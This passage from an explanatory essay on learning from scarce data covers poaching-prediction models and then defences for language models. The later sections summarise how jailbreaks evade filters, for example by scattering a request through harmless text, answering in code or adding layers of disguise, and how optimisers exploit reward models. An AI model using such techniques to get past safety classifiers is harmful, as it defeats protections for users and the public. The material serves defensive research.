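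Kar and colleagues compared 41 models in 193 variants. They trained on records from 2003 onwards and tested on 2014 and 2015. Their main score suits data in which finds are reliable but the absence of a find is not:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{share of attacked cells flagged})^2}{\text{share of all cells flagged}}$$

Flagging every cell gives a score of 1.

| Model | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
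| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 1.08 |
| One ordinary decision tree | 1.80 | 2.01 |
| INTERCEPT (vote of five trees) | 5.83 | 3.46 |

Kar and colleagues describe the improvement in 2015 as 3.5-fold, although these scores give a ratio of 3.2. That year, 63% of the cells that INTERCEPT flagged had recorded attacks, compared with 13% for CAPTURE. Rangers changed how they collected data in 2015, which made the test harder.

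CAPTURE may have scored low partly because Kar and colleagues converted its probabilities into yes-or-no predictions by flagging every cell at or above the average probability. This rule tends to flag many cells when attacks are rare. Luck probably contributed to the best result, since there were 193 variants and only two test years.

Rangers then tried INTERCEPT for a month in two areas of about nine square kilometres each, which they had rarely patrolled. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares, an active snare and 19 signs of trespassing. The total of 25 findings was about 11 times the historical monthly average there, and the four findings related to animal poaching were about 4.5 times the average. The trial had no comparison areas, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the quality of the predictions and how much from searching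 neglected ground more thoroughly.

### Whether CAPTURE overfitted

Kar and colleagues concluded that a complex model "can backfire when there does not exist sufficient data to support it". Later papers repeat this explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed.

CAPTURE has only 18 weights, and each layer is a linear rule passed through a fixed curve. It is complex mainly because its designers built in a theory of how poaching and detection work. INTERCEPT, a vote of five decision trees, can represent a much wider range of patterns, such as a road's effect varying with the terrain, so it may well be the more complex model if complexity means flexibility.

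Kar and colleagues also tried simplifying CAPTURE by replacing its detection layer with a one-parameter formula, partly to reduce overfitting. In a version of CAPTURE that used past patrols, this change lowered the score for predicting attacks from 1.29 to 0.87 in 2014 and from 0.87 to 0.69 in 2015, though it slightly improved predictions of what rangers would find. Logistic regression, which is simpler still, predicted no attacks.

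Another explanation they offer concerns the fitting method. Expectation-maximisation fits CAPTURE to what rangers find, and many combinations of attack and detection probabilities fit equally well. If rangers find snares in 4% of their visits to a type of cell, poachers may attack 80% of such cells and escape detection 95% of the time, or attack 4% of them and always be detected. CAPTURE sometimes settled on the high-attack extreme, predicting an almost certain attack in 80% of cells. More records of the same kind would not rule this out, but repeated visits to the same cell within a short period would help.

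CAPTURE may also have been too rigid. In *Taking it for a Test Drive* (2017), Gholami, Ford and colleagues point out that CAPTURE uses one set of weights for the whole park, ignoring local differences between poachers, and does not let poaching in one cell affect its neighbours. Both faults cause bias, and a richer model could correct them. The success of the flexible Lipschitz model in the same park also suggests that poachers' behaviour is too complicated for SUQR to describe.

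Variance still seems to have been a serious problem. CAPTURE's patrol weights were unstable, and a single decision tree did worse than CAPTURE in 2014. INTERCEPT did better only by combining the votes of five trees. Since voting mainly reduces variance, INTERCEPT's success is evidence for controlling variance, but little evidence for choosing a model with fewer parameters.

### Using a complex model only where data suffice

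Gholami and colleagues varied the complexity of their model across the park, which they divided into 22 clusters. In most clusters they used only *bagging*, which fits many decision trees to random resamples of the records and averages their predictions. In the 15% of clusters where rangers had recorded the most poaching per kilometre walked, they added a model that links each cell to its neighbours and to its own past. This applies the cut-off rule for adding complexity separately to each area.

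| Model | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every cell with a past recorded attack | 4.09 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 | 2.23 |
| Bagged trees | 6.18 | 3.83 | 4.75 |
| Bagged trees plus the extra model where data suffice | 6.44 | 4.32 | 4.88 |

The extra model helped a little in each year. Gholami and colleagues chose the 15% figure using the 2014 test results, so the gains in 2015 and 2016 are better evidence. When they fitted one version of the extra model to the whole park and used it in every regularly patrolled cell, the scores fell to 1.44, 1.14 and 0.91. It used the same weights everywhere, so the drop may come as much from ignoring local differences as from using the model where data were thin.

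The method in the first row of the table needs no fitting, and it beat INTERCEPT in 2016. The INTERCEPT scores for 2014 and 2015 come from the earlier paper, whose test sets contained a smaller share of attacked cells, so comparisons in those years are only approximate. Even so, with records this sparse, it is hard to do much better than a list of past trouble spots.

The hybrid model also had a better field test than INTERCEPT. Over five months, rangers patrolled 27 areas of nine square kilometres each without knowing the model's predictions. In the five areas with high predicted poaching, they made 15 snare observations over about 130 kilometres. In the 22 areas with low predicted poaching, they made four over about 322 kilometres. The rate per kilometre was about nine times higher in the areas with high predictions, but all 15 observations there came from two of the five areas, so the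 size of the difference is uncertain.

Data were even scarcer at a reserve in north-eastern China where rangers look for snares that threaten Siberian tigers. Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching*, had an average of about 30 records of poaching per season and more than 9,000 records of patrols that found none. On the same type of measure as above, 1,000 bagged trees scored 14.60 and an ensemble of small neural networks scored 3.26. Each network had only 13 neurons, so its size alone does not explain the poor result. Both methods predicted no attacks anywhere unless the positive records were duplicated during training.

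Gurumurthy and colleagues then tried to replace missing data with expert knowledge. They grouped similar cells into clusters and asked local experts to rate the threat in each cluster from 1 to 10. They added unpatrolled cells with high ratings to the training data as positive examples and randomly chosen unpatrolled cells as negative ones. This raised the trees' score to 15.42. Adding only the positive examples cut the score to 4.99, because the model then raised too many false alarms.

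In another attempt, the experts named the ranges of individual features, such as distance to a village, that they associated with snares. Training examples based on these ranges lowered the score from 14.05 to 10.88, even after the researchers discarded the ranges that clearly conflicted with the records. About 30 positive records per season are hardly enough to check such advice.

### WILDFLOW

*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents WILDFLOW, the most complex poaching model so far. WILDFLOW uses *flow matching*, a method related to diffusion. A flow model gradually moves a starting point, in directions learned from data, until it becomes a plausible example of what the model should generate, in this case a map of poaching risk for the whole area.

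Diffusion models have to start from random noise, but a flow model can start anywhere. WILDFLOW starts from the forecast of a simple linear model plus a little noise:

$$\psi^{(0)} = b(C) + \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{d\psi^{(s)}}{ds} = v(\psi^{(s)}, s)$$

Here ψ is the risk map on a logarithmic scale, b(C) is the linear forecast from terrain, weather and last month's patrols, and v is a neural network that passes information between neighbouring cells. As s goes from 0 to 1, the network turns the linear forecast into the final map, so it only has to learn how the truth differs from that forecast. This resembles shrinking estimates towards a prior guess, with a fitted linear model as the guess instead of zero.

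Like CAPTURE, WILDFLOW has a separate model of detection. It treats each visit to a cell within a month as its own observation, so the pattern of finds over repeated visits gives some evidence of how often rangers miss snares. Training has two stages. First, an encoder and the detection model learn to infer hidden risk from the patrol records. The flow network then learns to reproduce the inferred risk without using the current month's finds.

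Kong and colleagues tested seven models in two Ugandan parks, using the same simple type of detection model for each. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the attacked cells with few false alarms. The table gives averages over the test years.

| Model | Murchison Falls, 2017–2021 | Queen Elizabeth, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
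| Gaussian process | 0.342 | 0.161 |
| Three-layer neural network | 0.349 | 0.167 |
| Transformer | 0.343 | 0.164 |
| Diffusion model | 0.347 | 0.155 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
| WILDFLOW | 0.411 | 0.205 |

Logistic regression, the simplest model, beat every other model except WILDFLOW at Queen Elizabeth and all but two at Murchison Falls. Kong and colleagues attribute this to small, noisy data, on which simpler models are less prone to overfitting. The graph network's lead over logistic regression at Murchison Falls depends on 2019, when it scored 0.526. In the other four years it averaged 0.348, compared with 0.358 for logistic regression.

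WILDFLOW did not score highest every year. At Murchison Falls, it scored 0.409 in 2019, far below the graph network, and was slightly below the graph network in 2021. At Queen Elizabeth in 2014, it scored 0.116, below both the graph network (0.136) and logistic regression (0.119).

Without the linear start, the flow model averages about 0.372 at Murchison Falls, almost the same as logistic regression. The extra flexibility therefore adds very little by itself, but it adds 0.044 when it builds on the simpler model. Removing the detection model, which represents how the records arise, has a larger effect. WILDFLOW's average falls to about 0.297, well below that of logistic regression with a detection model, and this drop is larger than any difference between the full models in the table.

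At Murchison Falls, WILDFLOW tended to improve most on logistic regression in cells whose neighbours had received more patrols. Patrols can push poachers into nearby cells, and a model that treats each cell separately cannot easily represent this. The extra complexity seems to have helped where there was a real pattern to capture.

These results cover only areas in and around the cells with the most recorded poaching, so they do not show how well the models find new poaching hotspots. Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, which would have tested the overfitting explanation directly. When they published the paper, they were still planning field trials in Uganda and Nigeria.

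### Why older records are of limited use

Some parks have 20 years of patrol records, but Kong and colleagues trained on only the three years before each test year. Staffing, land use and the prices of illegal wildlife products change over time, so old records can be a poor guide to current risk. Combining records from different parks does not solve the shortage of data, because terrain, ranger resources and poaching patterns differ too much between them.

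A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that the risk in a cell rises by 0.3 each year and that each year's record measures it with a standard error of 1. If the defender forecasts next year's risk by averaging the last m years, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{m} + \Big(0.3\,\frac{m+1}{2}\Big)^2$$

The first term is variance, which falls as the defender adds years of data. The second is squared bias, which rises because the data are then older on average. The error is 1.09 with one year, 0.69 with three and 2.82 with ten. A model that includes the trend could use all ten years, but it would have another parameter to estimate and would fail if the trend changed. Assuming a steady trend is risky because poachers may also change their behaviour in response to the patrols.

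### Training for better patrols

All of these models learn to predict attacks as accurately as possible, but rangers need good patrols, and some prediction errors do not affect patrols at all. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three targets, one patrol and a rational attacker. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the defender values them equally. The best plan covers each of the first two targets half of the time and ignores the third.

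If the defender estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the calculated plan is still the best one, even though every estimate is wrong. Estimates of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 are five times closer in total, but they lead the defender to move some coverage to the third target. The attacker then succeeds about 56% of the time instead of 50%. (Both figures assume that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one that suits the defender.)

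Perrault and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to maximise the defender's expected payoff, an approach they call *game-focused* learning. In each training step, the network predicts how attractive the targets are, a solver calculates the best patrols for that prediction, and the algorithm estimates how well those patrols would have done. It then adjusts the network to improve the result.

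The estimate requires knowing how attackers would have responded to patrols that never took place. SUQR allows this because it separates the effect of coverage from the attractiveness of each target. If the defender knows $w_1$, they can infer the targets' relative attractiveness from the recorded attacks and then calculate how attackers would respond to any other patrols. But learning $w_1$ requires varied past patrols, as in the example with two cells. Perrault and colleagues gave every method in their experiments the value of $w_1$.

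In simulations, game-focused learning usually led to better patrols than training a network of the same design to predict attacks, with early stopping and another standard precaution against overfitting. This was especially so with few training games, few attacks per game or many features. Training to predict attacks caught up as data increased, and it did better when there were few features.

On data from human volunteers, the game-focused network's predictions were 2–20% worse by the usual measure of loss, but its patrols were generally better. With 24 targets, its largest advantage in expected payoff was 66%, with only one recorded attack per training game. When the number of attacks was varied with eight targets, its largest advantage was 28%, at five attacks per game. Game-focused learning is not always better when data are scarcest, since the ordinary method did better with eight targets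 and fewer than ten training games.

The game-focused network made smaller errors on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger errors on the others. Perrault and colleagues also tested whether it handled uncertainty about the attacker better, but the simulations contradicted this, because its advantage was greater when the ordinary network predicted well. Both networks had the same design, so the improvement did not come from a difference in model complexity. Game-focused learning used the limited data to learn what affected the patrols. However, the experiments did not include any poachers, and the method assumes that the defender sees every attack, which rangers do not.

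## Protecting language models with few examples of attack

The poaching models had to learn almost everything from a few hundred records. A filter for a language model has much less to learn from examples of an attack, because developers usually build it from another language model. That model already learned what requests mean and which topics are dangerous during *pretraining* on an enormous amount of text. Developers need the known examples of an attack only to correct the filter's mistakes.

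The task typically begins with a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets harmful answers from a model trained to refuse them. The developer finds a handful of examples and must use them to update the filter so that it blocks the new attack and its variants without refusing many harmless requests. Filters need these updates because their earlier training often fails to carry over to new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, an open filter with 8 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests. The filter blocked 72% of them when they were worded plainly, and 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised in three ways that were absent from its training.

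### What a head start changes

Suppose pretraining supplies every weight in the 100-weight rule, and each is wrong by 0.02. The worst error is then 2.0. Without pretraining, the lowest worst error a defender with 100 examples can achieve is 3.04, using the twelve-weight rule.

Suppose a new attack changes the problem so that one weight is wrong by 0.5, which raises the worst error to 2.48. If the defender knows which weight it is and re-estimates it from 100 examples, the worst error falls to about 2.06. Re-estimating all 100 weights from the same examples would raise it to 7.98.

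The cut-off of 0.798/√n still holds, but it now applies to the size of each correction instead of the size of each weight. A correction of 0.02 is worth estimating only with about 1,600 examples or more. A large pretrained model is therefore not a handicap if the defender changes little of it. But the small errors from pretraining remain, and an attacker can still exploit their combined effect.

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a pretrained model on new examples. A common method, low-rank adaptation, restricts the change by leaving each large table of weights fixed and adding the product of two thin tables to it. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin tables of width eight contain 65,536 adjustable numbers in total, about 0.4% of the original table's 16.8 million.

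### Rapid response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well developers can update a filter after seeing only a few attacks. They used six families of jailbreak, some of which disguise a harmful request while others lead up to it gradually. For each family, they prepared attacks using three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. They let the defences learn from a few attacks in one set, then tested them on the same kind of attack in another set and on an unfamiliar variant, such as one with an extra layer of disguise, in the last. They also measured how often the updated system refused harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

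Each defence had access to generated variants of the observed attacks. A language model with 70 billion parameters summarised the strategy of an observed attack and then wrote a similar attack aimed at a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per family. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the results:

- fine-tuning the filter, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, by low-rank adaptation;
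- showing the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new request;
- fitting a logistic regression to numerical summaries of the requests;
- asking a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks;
- asking a language model to write a reminder of ethical guidelines, which the system adds to users' requests.

With one observed example from each family, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%, averaged over three protected models. The text patterns reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they and the logistic regression lost much more of their effect on the variants than fine-tuning did. Most defences improved with more observed examples. The fine-tuned filter, which had by far the most parameters, gave the largest reduction for a given number of examples, even when real examples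 were scarcest.

All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system. Fine-tuning added the fewest refusals, but the comparison is probably biased in its favour. Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training data unchanged, and the harmless requests in both the training and test data came from WildChat. They acknowledge that part of the benefit may come from fitting the filter to WildChat, so refusals could rise more on requests from other sources.

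### Examples, variants and the generator

To separate the effect of the variants from the effect of the real examples, Peng and colleagues kept one observed attack per family and varied how many times they tried to generate variants. When they generated none, they repeated the observed attack until the dataset was as large as before. In that case, the fine-tuned filter let through 12% of attacks, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 attempts per family, it let through about 1.3%. The failure rates of the text patterns and the logistic regression roughly halved, while that of the added reminder hardly fell.

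Without variants, however, the reminder did better than fine-tuning. This fits the argument about scarce data, since the reminder doesn't change the model's weights, while fine-tuning adjusts many of them. Fine-tuning, the more flexible defence, did better only after the generator supplied varied training data.

The generator's quality mattered less than the number of variants. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced the fine-tuned filter's failure rate by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady across the generators in between. The other defences improved very little. Even the standard generator made mistakes, and some of its variants no longer contained the harmful request.

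The generated images that help on CIFAR-10 come from a model trained on the same photographs as the classifier. For language models, the generator adds knowledge from outside the filter's training data. It can identify the strategy in a single attack and apply it to many other topics, so the filter can learn to detect the strategy whatever the topic. One example is enough only because the generator's existing knowledge covers most of what the example contains.

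The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack after it happens. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks to evade it, and that responding after an attack is not enough if a single harmful answer can cause great damage.

### Updating a filter in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the security company Sangfor Technologies uses commercially to update a filter of 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which language models expand into about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having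 to take over.

The harmless samples prevent the filter from learning a shortcut that works in training, such as blocking a whole topic. When the threat is a new harmful topic, like helping people to gamble, every harmless sample is a legitimate request about the same topic. The system also runs the current filter on the new samples and adjusts the training set to include more of the kinds the filter misclassifies.

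On six new threats, the updated filter outperformed fixed filters with up to 9 billion parameters. This suggests that relevant data mattered more than size, although the fixed filters were not trained on the new threats and Ming and colleagues built the tests themselves. The system can also miss rare attacks, because its automatic search for new harmful topics alerts staff only when it finds a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations.

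### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also generate training data before an attack appears. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic started from a "constitution" listing harmful and permitted content. Language models used it to generate many training examples, which the researchers altered in various ways and combined with large pools of harmless text. One classifier screened requests and another screened answers as the model produced them.

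The successor system dealt with weaknesses that more data of the same kind might not have fixed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a request through harmless text or have the model answer in coded language. The classifier that checked answers did not receive the request, so it sometimes could not recognise the code.

The remedy was to have the request classifier judge the request and answer together, without special training for the new role. In tests with human attackers, serious vulnerabilities fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. These counts are small, and if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. Two later systems that also judged requests and answers together had 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts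 and 1 in 198,000, which makes a real improvement more likely. The tests did not all use the same protected model or questions.

The last of these systems uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the protected model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned classifier. The system then combines the two scores. It refused 0.05% of real requests, compared with 0.38% originally reported for the 2025 system.

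The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the generated training data. On about 7,000 recorded conversations from human attackers, it blocked attacks almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Probes and fine-tuned classifiers

A probe may have only a few thousand weights to fit, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts billions. If the usual argument about variance applies, probes should do better when there are few labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods at recognising conversations that could lead to serious harm. They trained both on generated examples and tested them on six other datasets. The probes read one layer of a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned classifiers had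 1 to 12 billion parameters.

With the full training set, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than the probes, but the probes used small training sets more efficiently. The best probe with little data simply averaged the activations over the conversation. More elaborate probes, which gave some words more weight than others, needed a minimum amount of data to overtake it.

These results fit the argument, but the probe also draws on a much larger pretrained model, so its advantage may come from that model as well as from having fewer weights to fit. The fine-tuned models' results also varied a lot between training runs, and one with 12 billion parameters did worse than the one with 8 billion. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes similar confounding in published comparisons of safety filters, which often change the base model, its size, the training data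 and the method of adaptation all at once.

Adding 32 labelled conversations from the kind of traffic the probes would monitor clearly improved them. With enough such examples, they outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model prompted to classify conversations. McKenzie and colleagues did not give these examples to the fine-tuned classifiers, so the experiment does not show whether probes or fine-tuned classifiers adapt better.

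### Varying the number of labels

Wu and Wei (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained two kinds of probe on 20 language models, with between 32 and a million labels. The simple probe reads one layer at the last word or word fragment, while the richer one reads every layer throughout the text. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the simple probe has 3,584 weights and the richer one has 100,352.

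Both probes used the same pretrained 32-billion-parameter model. At telling true statements from false ones, the simple probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels and the richer one did better with more, as expected from the argument about complexity. Wu and Wei had predicted a crossing at 9,300 labels from results on smaller models. The crossing point varies between tasks and models, and a fixed rule of switching at 10,000 labels chose the better probe, or one almost as good, in only 68% of cases.

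The size of the pretrained model had the opposite effect. Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as the chance that it scores a random harmless example above a random harmful one (or, in this task, a true statement above a false one), so guessing gives 0.5. For the richer probe on one family of models, they fitted

$$E(N,D) = F + (0.5-F)\,\frac{3400}{3400+D\sqrt N},\qquad F = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

Here N is the pretrained model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and F is the error that remains with unlimited labels. The table gives the errors from this formula.

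| Pretrained model | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

By this formula, 1,000 labels on the largest model achieve about as much as a million on the smallest. The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03, but the measurements show the same trend. The largest model needed 240 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the smallest needed 8,200.

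Larger models have more activations, so a probe on one usually has more weights to fit. The probe still needs fewer labels, presumably because the larger model already represents the relevant distinction more clearly. When data are scarce, it is therefore reasonable for a defender to simplify the part fitted to the labels, but a poor idea to use a simpler pretrained model.

Wu and Wei deliberately made their task hard by using pairs of examples that differed only in the few words that decided the label. Many publicly available safety datasets are so much easier that a probe came close to its best score with 32 labels. All the tests used fixed examples, so they do not measure how well a probe works against an attacker who searches for its mistakes.

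### Learning from one to ten bad examples

Normal examples can be plentiful even when attacks are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten examples of either spam or dishonest answers, along with hundreds or thousands of normal examples. On average, this worked better than training on equal numbers of each. The best probes' scores rose by about 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The advantage almost disappeared with 50 or more bad examples.

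They also generated extra bad examples. Doubling the number of bad examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing it 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. The generated messages were often alike, and the probes seem to have learned the generator's style. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, hundreds of variants per attack helped. One likely reason is that the variants covered many different harmful requests.

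*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examined why some probes need more examples than others. Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came close to their best scores with 80 generated examples, while probes that checked whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed several times as many. But in all three tasks, a probe typically made half of its total improvement on any one kind of conversation after 7 to 11 examples of that kind.

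A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation recognised the other kinds almost perfectly. Training on one way of ignoring an instruction was much less help in recognising other ways, so the probe needed examples of each. If attacks behave similarly, a few examples may be enough to detect a new variant of a known attack, but detecting an unrelated attack would require examples of it. These totals somewhat understate the data needed, because Checkervarty also used hundreds of other labelled conversations to decide when to stop training.

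### Reward models and the number of comparisons

When the adversary is an optimiser that exploits a reward model, the scarce data are human comparisons of answers. The older experiments by Gao and colleagues used reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models led to a higher peak in the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, size hardly helped, but it did no harm. Above that number, all the reward models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

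Four passes through the same comparisons led to the same true score as one pass, while four times as many comparisons led to a substantially better score. A stronger opponent made less difference than might be expected. When Gao and colleagues optimised a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of one of 1.2 billion, the true score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer should optimise given M comparisons. Suppose that the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all answers is relevant to a given request. Let K measure how far optimisation moves the language model from its original behaviour. The average improvement in true quality is then at most

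$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit has two parts because either optimisation or data can be scarce. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about others. The best of 2pM random answers exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log(2pM)), so no method of using the comparisons can gain much more than that. If p is 1, this limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Picking the best of N answers gives a K of about log N − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons can justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. Optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

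Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The highest true score grew roughly with the square root of log M at every size, even when a third of the labels were wrong. But they located each peak using the true scores, which a real developer does not have. Their smallest dataset also covered only two requests, so it lacked variety as well as quantity.

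Pretrained knowledge can reduce the number of human comparisons needed. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a probe that learned from 500 labelled comparisons and then labelled the rest of a larger dataset. Language models trained on the probe's labels did about as well as models trained on 50,000 original labels, and training the probe on more than 500 examples did not improve it. Of the two methods used to train the language models, one broke down more often with the probe's labels and the other with the original labels.

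The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality when developers trained the language model directly on comparisons. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. A simple model can thus give an optimiser a shortcut to exploit, which is the usual objection to simple defences.

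### Errors inherited from pretraining

A filter built on a pretrained model also inherits that model's weaknesses. Peng and colleagues found that their filter still tended to follow instructions, as ordinary language models do. Text inside a request could therefore influence how the filter classified it. This tendency came from the filter's earlier training, not from an unlucky sample of attacks.

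The probes of McKenzie and colleagues made a different kind of mistake. One probe rated a harmless question about a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency". Humour or respectable wording, such as "responsible money laundering", sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request. Some of these mistakes may have occurred because certain words often appeared with a particular label in the generated training examples, and better examples might correct them. Others may come from how the pretrained model interprets the text, which a probe cannot change.

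In Wu and Wei's formula, the error F is a form of bias, so it remains however many labels the developer collects. It falls only if the developer uses a better pretrained model or, to some extent, a probe that reads more of the model's activations. An attacker may find such errors more easily than errors caused by a small training sample. If the pretrained model is public, the attacker can experiment on a copy without sending suspicious requests to the real defence, and several defences built on that model may share the same weakness.

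Combining models with different weaknesses can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a fine-tuned classifier trained on the same data differed more in how they ranked attacks than two fine-tuned classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's blocked more attacks than using either alone or combining the two classifiers.
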